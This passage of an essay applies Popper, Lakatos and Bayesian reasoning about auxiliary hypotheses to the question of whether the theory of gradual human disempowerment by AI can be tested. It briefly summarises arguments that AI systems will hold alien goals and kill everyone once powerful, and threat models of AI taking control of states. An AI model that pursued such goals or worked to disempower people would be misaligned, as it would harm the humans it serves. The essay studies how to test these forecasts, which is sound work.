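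A determined proponent could blame the assumptions every time a prediction fails. The philosopher Karl Popper objected to explanations that people invent after a failure merely to save a theory. In the late nineteenth century, for example, most physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the ether, but experiments by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley seemed to contradict this. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz answered that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the right size to produce those results. Popper thought their explanation only made the theory agree with the experiments again.

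Some rescues after the fact turn out to be right, however. Astronomers had known for decades that Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. In 1845, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the gravity of an unknown planet would explain the irregularities. A year later, astronomers observed the planet, now called Neptune. The error was in assuming that astronomers already knew all the planets, not in Newton's theory.

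Le Verrier then tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit also departed slightly from Newton's theory. He proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, and several astronomers reported seeing it. He died convinced that Vulcan existed, but it doesn't. The error was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without another planet.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's work, proposed a sensible test for these cases. He thought scientists protect a theory's central claims with auxiliary hypotheses, which they may reasonably change when a prediction fails. A change is progressive if it predicts something new and observation confirms at least some of it. Adding Neptune was progressive because astronomers looked for the planet and found it. Adding Vulcan also produced new predictions, which made the planet worth looking for, but those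 predictions failed.

So it is not always immediately clear whether a rescue is good. A proponent who raises the milestone from 75% to 95% in 2050 has predicted little beyond another long wait. Another proponent might say that people kept their influence because the state still needed them for physical work. Anyone could test this explanation immediately, because it implies that people should have lost more influence in countries where robots already do most of the physical work. The explanation gains support if they have, as the Neptune hypothesis did, and fails like the Vulcan hypothesis if those countries are no different.

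### Dividing the blame

Duhem's point leaves open how much blame the theory deserves compared with the assumptions. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling used Bayes' rule to divide the blame. One of his examples was a nineteenth-century mismatch between the Moon's observed motion and calculations based on Newton's theory. The calculations also assumed that friction from the tides was too small to matter. Before taking the mismatch into account, Dorling gave the theory a 90% chance of being true and the assumption about tides a 60% chance. He then estimated how likely the mismatch was depending on whether the theory and the assumption were true. With those estimates, the theory's probability stayed close to 90%, while the assumption's fell to less than 1%.

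Michael Strevens, in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think that nobody can divide the blame. His alternative assumes that the failed prediction matters only because it shows that the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis are not both true. Let *H* be the theory, *A* the hypothesis that AI has reached the milestone, and *E* the observation that the predicted loss did not come. If *A* is equally likely whether or not *H* is true, the version of Strevens's formula that Gershman gives becomes

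$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H) \times (1 - P(A))}{1 - P(H) \times P(A)}$$

Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance and is 90% certain that AI has reached the milestone. In 1,000 such cases, the theory is true in 500, and AI has also reached the milestone in 450 of those. The absence of disempowerment rules out these 450. That leaves 50 cases in which the theory is true and 500 in which it is false, so the theory's probability falls to 9%. If the same person is only 20% certain that AI has reached the milestone, the absence of disempowerment rules out 100 cases, and the probability falls only to 44%.

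| Certainty that AI has reached the milestone | Belief in the theory afterwards, starting from 50% | Belief in the theory afterwards, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

A vague milestone therefore protects the theory from testing. If the milestone is "AI does most of the thinking that matters", people could argue for decades without becoming much more than 50% confident that AI has passed it. Someone who initially gave the theory a 50% chance of being true would then still give it at least a one-in-three chance, however much work AI took over. With a milestone that a statistical office measures, such as a substitution share of 75%, people will eventually be almost certain whether AI has passed it.

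If AI has made little progress by 2050, a proponent should doubt that it has reached the milestone, so the small fall to 44% is correct and not a sign of evasion. A problem arises when nobody has said what would count as reaching the milestone, because then better evidence about AI would not settle whether it had.

People can also follow the formula correctly and end up disagreeing more about the facts. Suppose a believer who gives the theory 90% and a sceptic who gives it 10% are both 90% certain that AI has reached the milestone. After the predicted disempowerment fails to happen, the believer is only 47% certain that AI reached the milestone, while the sceptic is still 89% certain. To the sceptic, the believer seems to be rewriting history. Gershman argues that strong beliefs can survive contrary evidence in such cases through ordinary rational inference, without wishful thinking. The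 two could have avoided this quarrel by agreeing in 2027 who would announce that AI had reached the milestone.

Several reasonable assumptions can together protect a theory from testing as much as a single doubtful assumption can. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI has reached the milestone, a 70% chance that enough time has passed, and a 70% chance that the measures would detect a loss of human power. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 34%, and finding no loss lowers belief in the theory from 50% to 40%. If the test depended only on the first assumption, belief would fall to 23%. A forecaster who wants to test the theory should settle as many of the assumptions as possible beforehand.

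Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied to Strevens in 2005 that his simplification is much stronger than it looks and makes Duhem's problem too easy. In this example, it assumes that a quiet period is equally likely in every case that the missing loss doesn't rule out. Someone who thinks that even partial automation does some damage would reject that assumption. Suppose they expect only a 70% chance of quiet if the theory is true and AI hasn't reached the milestone, but are certain of quiet if the theory is false. If they are 20% sure that AI has reached the milestone, their belief in the theory falls to 36% instead of 44%. The formula is still a useful guide to how vagueness protects a theory, but the exact figures depend on what the theory predicts for the years before the milestone.

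### Five tests for a condition

These ideas suggest five questions to ask about any condition that someone attaches to a prediction:

- **Was it stated before the failure?** A condition that appears only afterwards may exist just to explain the failure away, as Popper complained about the ether.
- **Does it have independent support?** *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that Duhem's problem does not defeat Popper's approach, because scientists can also test the auxiliary hypotheses and see how well they hold up.
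- **Can someone check it without looking at the outcome?** If the only evidence that AI hasn't reached the milestone is that people still have influence, the argument is circular.
- **Does it forbid anything?** There has to be some possible result that would count against the theory and the condition together.
- **Does it stay fixed?** A forecaster who can move the milestone after every failure never has to accept one.

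A condition doesn't have to do well on all five questions. Le Verrier and Adams proposed Neptune only after Newton's theory had run into trouble, so their proposal fails the question about timing. But anyone with a good telescope could check for the planet, and an empty patch of sky would have counted against the proposal. A condition added late deserves more suspicion, but it can overcome that by doing well on the other questions.

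The threshold reading only partly passes the question about timing. Kulveit and colleagues published the argument behind it in January 2025, before any of its predictions could have failed, so a proponent who says in 2036 that AI still does too little of the work will be using an argument made in advance. But the paper's main argument sets no numerical milestone, and anyone who announces in 2036 that the threshold was always 90% will be adding that number after seeing the result. Proponents can still prevent this by publishing numbers now, like those in the previous section's sample predictions.

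The threshold reading has some independent support from economic models with bottlenecks, which economists have reason to study regardless of any concern about disempowerment. The political half of the theory has less support because these models don't include a government.

In principle, people could measure the substitution share without looking at elections or wages. Until someone does, proponents will be tempted to infer it from the outcome. They could argue that if AI had really replaced humans, humans would no longer be in charge. That argument sounds reasonable to someone who already accepts the theory, but it makes the theory impossible to refute.

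Proponents can also say that prosperity is hiding a loss of influence. If they can explain any decade without visible disempowerment by saying either that AI hasn't replaced enough people or that the loss is hidden, no such decade will ever count against the theory. The claim about hidden losses can still be tested if proponents say what an observer should look for. For example, they might accept that a decade of growth counts against them if human customers still account for most spending and voters can still change the budget.

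Whether the threshold reading can be tested depends on its wording. The claim "People will lose control of the state within fifteen years after AI does 75% of cognitive work" would be refuted if people still had control fifteen years after that point. No observation could refute "There is some level of AI at which people lose control", because the level could always be higher. The second claim follows from the first, so a proponent can retreat to it without feeling that they have changed their mind. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* (Norton, 2025) gives an example of the same kind of retreat. Astronomers could refute the claim that a planet called Vulcan explains Mercury's orbit, but nobody could refute the claim that Newton's theory can explain it *somehow*.

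Moving the milestone is sometimes justified, but it should lower confidence in the theory. For example, a proponent might give the theory a 50% chance, split equally between three versions in which people lose control soon after AI does 50%, 75% or 90% of cognitive work. For simplicity, this proponent treats the loss of control as certain if a version is true, and as impossible if none is.

| AI has passed, without a loss | Versions that survive | Belief in the theory |
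|---|---|---|
| No milestone yet | 50%, 75% and 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% and 90% | 40% |
| 75% | 90% | 25% |
| 90% | None | 0% |

If AI passes the 50% threshold and humans are not disempowered, the proponent can honestly say that the threshold must be higher, but should then lower the theory's probability to 40%. Keeping the probability at 50% after moving the threshold ignores the failed prediction. A proponent who would go on to add a fourth version with a threshold of 95% and a fifth at 99% should have assigned some probability to those versions at the start.

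### The sceptic's condition

Sceptics can also use a condition to protect their predictions from testing. Suppose a sceptic predicts that AI will make most people richer and leave them in charge. In 2036 wages are flat, and the sceptic answers that AI has not yet diffused, meaning that organisations have not yet made it part of their ordinary work. By the same calculation, if the sceptic gave their view a 50% chance and there is only a 20% chance that AI has diffused enough to test it, the flat wages should lower their confidence to 44%.

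Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI would take decades to spread, so a sceptic who invokes this condition in 2036 isn't inventing it after the fact. The slow spread of earlier technologies also gives the condition independent support.

Whether the claim can be tested depends on what "diffused" means. A survey could measure the share of working hours in which people use AI, or the share of cognitive work that AI does instead of people, without looking at wages. But if AI has diffused only once it has made people richer, then flat wages count as proof that it hasn't diffused, however much people use it at work. This is circular in the same way as the proponent's claim that AI can't have replaced us because we are still in charge.

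The claim that AI will take decades to spread can be tested, because it would be false if AI did most cognitive work across the economy by the early 2030s. It is much harder to refute the claim that the benefits will come once AI has fully diffused. A sceptic could make that claim in 2036, if AI does 10% of cognitive work, and again in 2060, if it does 70%. To keep the condition fixed, the sceptic should say now what share of cognitive work would count as full diffusion.

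Ideally, both sides would name the same share. If they agree on 75% and a period of fifteen years, the proponent expects people to have lost control of the state by the end, and the sceptic expects them to have kept it. After fifteen years, neither could say "not yet" without admitting a mistake.

### Two histories of "not yet"

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" that the electric motor had once looked just as disappointing. American cities had power stations from the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. Reaching half took roughly another two decades. Productivity growth in manufacturing then rose sharply in the 1920s, and David estimated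 that the spread of electric motors accounted for about half of the acceleration.

Someone who said "not yet" about electric factories in 1905 would therefore have been right, and could have defended the claim at the time, because anyone could count the motors without looking at productivity. Factory owners also had an obvious reason to wait, since their steam engines still worked and the big gains required a new building. The excuse grew weaker each year as motors spread, and would eventually have stopped applying.

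David analyzed electrification in hindsight, but his argument about computers was closer to a prediction. US productivity growth did speed up in the mid-1990s, from about 1.5% a year to about 3%, then slowed again in the mid-2000s. This is encouraging but not conclusive for people who say "not yet" about AI. People also remember electricity because it succeeded, and a fair comparison would include technologies whose promised gains never came.

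Electrification also differs from disempowerment in that factory owners wanted the gains from electric motors and worked to get them, whereas most people don't want to lose their influence and will try to keep it. So even if AI takes over work as slowly and steadily as electric motors did, the economic effects needn't lead to the political ones.

Marxists also said "not yet" about their predictions, with less success. Karl Marx expected workers under capitalism to become more and more miserable until they revolted, but workers' living standards rose in the industrial countries. Popper judged that Marxism began as a testable theory and failed its tests, and that its followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. One explanation for the rise in living standards was that exploiting the colonies had paid for better conditions at home. In "The Open Society and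 Its Enemies", Popper answered that workers were also doing well in countries such as Sweden, where colonies had little or nothing to do with it.

Lakatos reached a similar verdict on Marxism in a 1973 lecture. He listed several of its bold predictions, including that workers would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most developed industrial society, and said that all of them had failed. Marxists explained each failure, but in his view they always did so after the event, and Marxism had never successfully predicted a striking new fact. By his standard, the theory was degenerating even if each explanation was plausible.

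Some defenders of Marx say he meant that workers would get a smaller share of what they produced, even if they became better off. If nobody is poorer in 2050, proponents of the disempowerment theory can similarly say that it was always about relative disempowerment, a fall in people's share of influence, rather than absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues are in a better position than Marx's defenders because they described both outcomes from the start. If incomes rise, proponents who describe both now won't be retreating, but those who warn the public about hunger and then switch to relative influence will be.

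The threshold reading currently resembles both histories. Like the electrification argument, it names something that people could count. But nobody is counting it yet, and its supporters haven't agreed on when a continued absence of disempowerment should count against the theory. Their theory will look more like the Marxist case with each new reason they have to find for another decade without disempowerment.

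### The charge of unfalsifiability

In November 2025, three co-founders of the AI company Mechanize accused some prominent AI pessimists of holding a theory that nothing could refute. Their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI systems trained with methods like today's will have alien goals and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. The essay therefore deals with the goals of AI systems and a sudden catastrophe, and doesn't discuss gradual disempowerment. Mechanize also has a stake in the argument, since the essay opens by noting that critics think the company's work will destroy the world.

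Barnett and colleagues say that a theory about how training shapes AI should make some predictions that can be tested on systems built before superintelligence, and that it is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it doesn't. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares explain away the friendly behaviour of current chatbots by saying that it reveals little about what the systems want. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. Many motives could explain the cookies, but nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence.

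They also reject the book's sharp distinction between the periods before and after AI can overpower humanity. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which people can see problems and correct them.

This last argument does bear on the threshold reading, which also expects the decisive losses only once AI passes a capability threshold. If AI does a quarter of a government's work, and then half, people should get some chance to see what happens to their influence. A proponent of the threshold reading can answer that they expect little to happen at those stages, and give economic reasons. That answer is legitimate as long as the proponent also says at which stage losses should become visible, because an answer that applied equally well to every stage would be a poor one.

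The charge of untestability applies less well to gradual disempowerment, because people would probably survive it for a long time and could still score the prediction. The theory also has implications that can be checked before the milestone, such as the order in which work, taxes and political influence change. But proponents who say only that something terrible will happen after AGI, without defining AGI, are open to much the same charge.

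Replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter defended arguments that rest on logic instead of experiments. The commenter argued that dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers produce it in weaker ones, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another commenter thought the essay should have answered a stronger argument that doesn't assume AI is alien. On that argument, even a superintelligence with ordinary human preferences could be dangerous, because people's preferences differ. Someone else objected that this would no longer be Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

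A lack of experiments doesn't make an argument invalid, but an argument is only as good as its premises, and people can often test a premise long before the conclusion comes true. For example, the claim that governments neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need can be tested on existing governments.

Two commenters also discussed a bet. A pessimist can't enjoy winnings that arrive after a catastrophe, so they proposed that the sceptic pay first. In one version, the sceptic would pay $1,000 now and get back $2,000, adjusted for the growth of global stocks, at the end of 2034 if the world was still carrying on normally. They hadn't settled the terms, but the idea is useful because a pessimist who accepts commits to a date and loses money if the world is still carrying on normally by then. A bet on gradual disempowerment could start when AI reaches an agreed milestone, which both sides would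 have to define before any money changed hands.

### Why falsifiability is not enough

Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks that falsifiability is the wrong standard and that good science is distinguished by how strongly the evidence supports it. Bad theories can also be falsifiable. Nineteenth-century believers in a flat Earth drew maps that put the southern tips of Africa and South America much too far apart, which any sailor could have refuted. Dowsers' claim that they can find underground water with a stick is also testable, and in 1986 the German government paid for a test with 500 of them.

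Good theories can also go untested for a long time. For most of its history, the theory of atoms concerned objects far too small for anyone to detect. Norton says this was a legitimate concern, but it would have been clumsy to group atoms with the spirits at a séance.

He also describes how the accusation can backfire. In 1999 the US National Academy of Sciences said that nobody could meaningfully test creationism. Creationists replied by naming evidence that would refute them, such as a realistic evolutionary path to the rotating motor that drives some bacteria. In 2008 the Academy described such a path, which answered them effectively but also showed that creationism was testable.

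Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable, but they also say that it most naturally predicts AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. If that is right, the theory is falsifiable, because it makes a prediction about current systems, and the evidence counts against it. Their better complaint is that the theory's defenders always find a way to say that the evidence fits.

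Norton accepts that this kind of complaint can be useful. He treats unfalsifiability as a possible symptom of one of two problems. Either the claim has so little contact with experience that no evidence bears on it, or evidence has already counted against it and its defenders have artfully evaded that evidence. The five questions about conditions help to find the second problem. They can't show that a theory is true, because a forecaster could publish a precise milestone in 2027, keep it fixed for thirty years and still be wrong.

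Following Norton's advice would mean spending less time on whether gradual disempowerment is scientific and more on the evidence for its premises. Some of that evidence could arrive well before AI does most cognitive work. Political scientists could study whether governments become less responsive when they need fewer soldiers or taxpayers, by comparing countries that discovered oil or abolished conscription at different times. If they found that responsiveness hardly changed, the theory would lose support this decade, even though its main prediction might not be testable until the 2050s.
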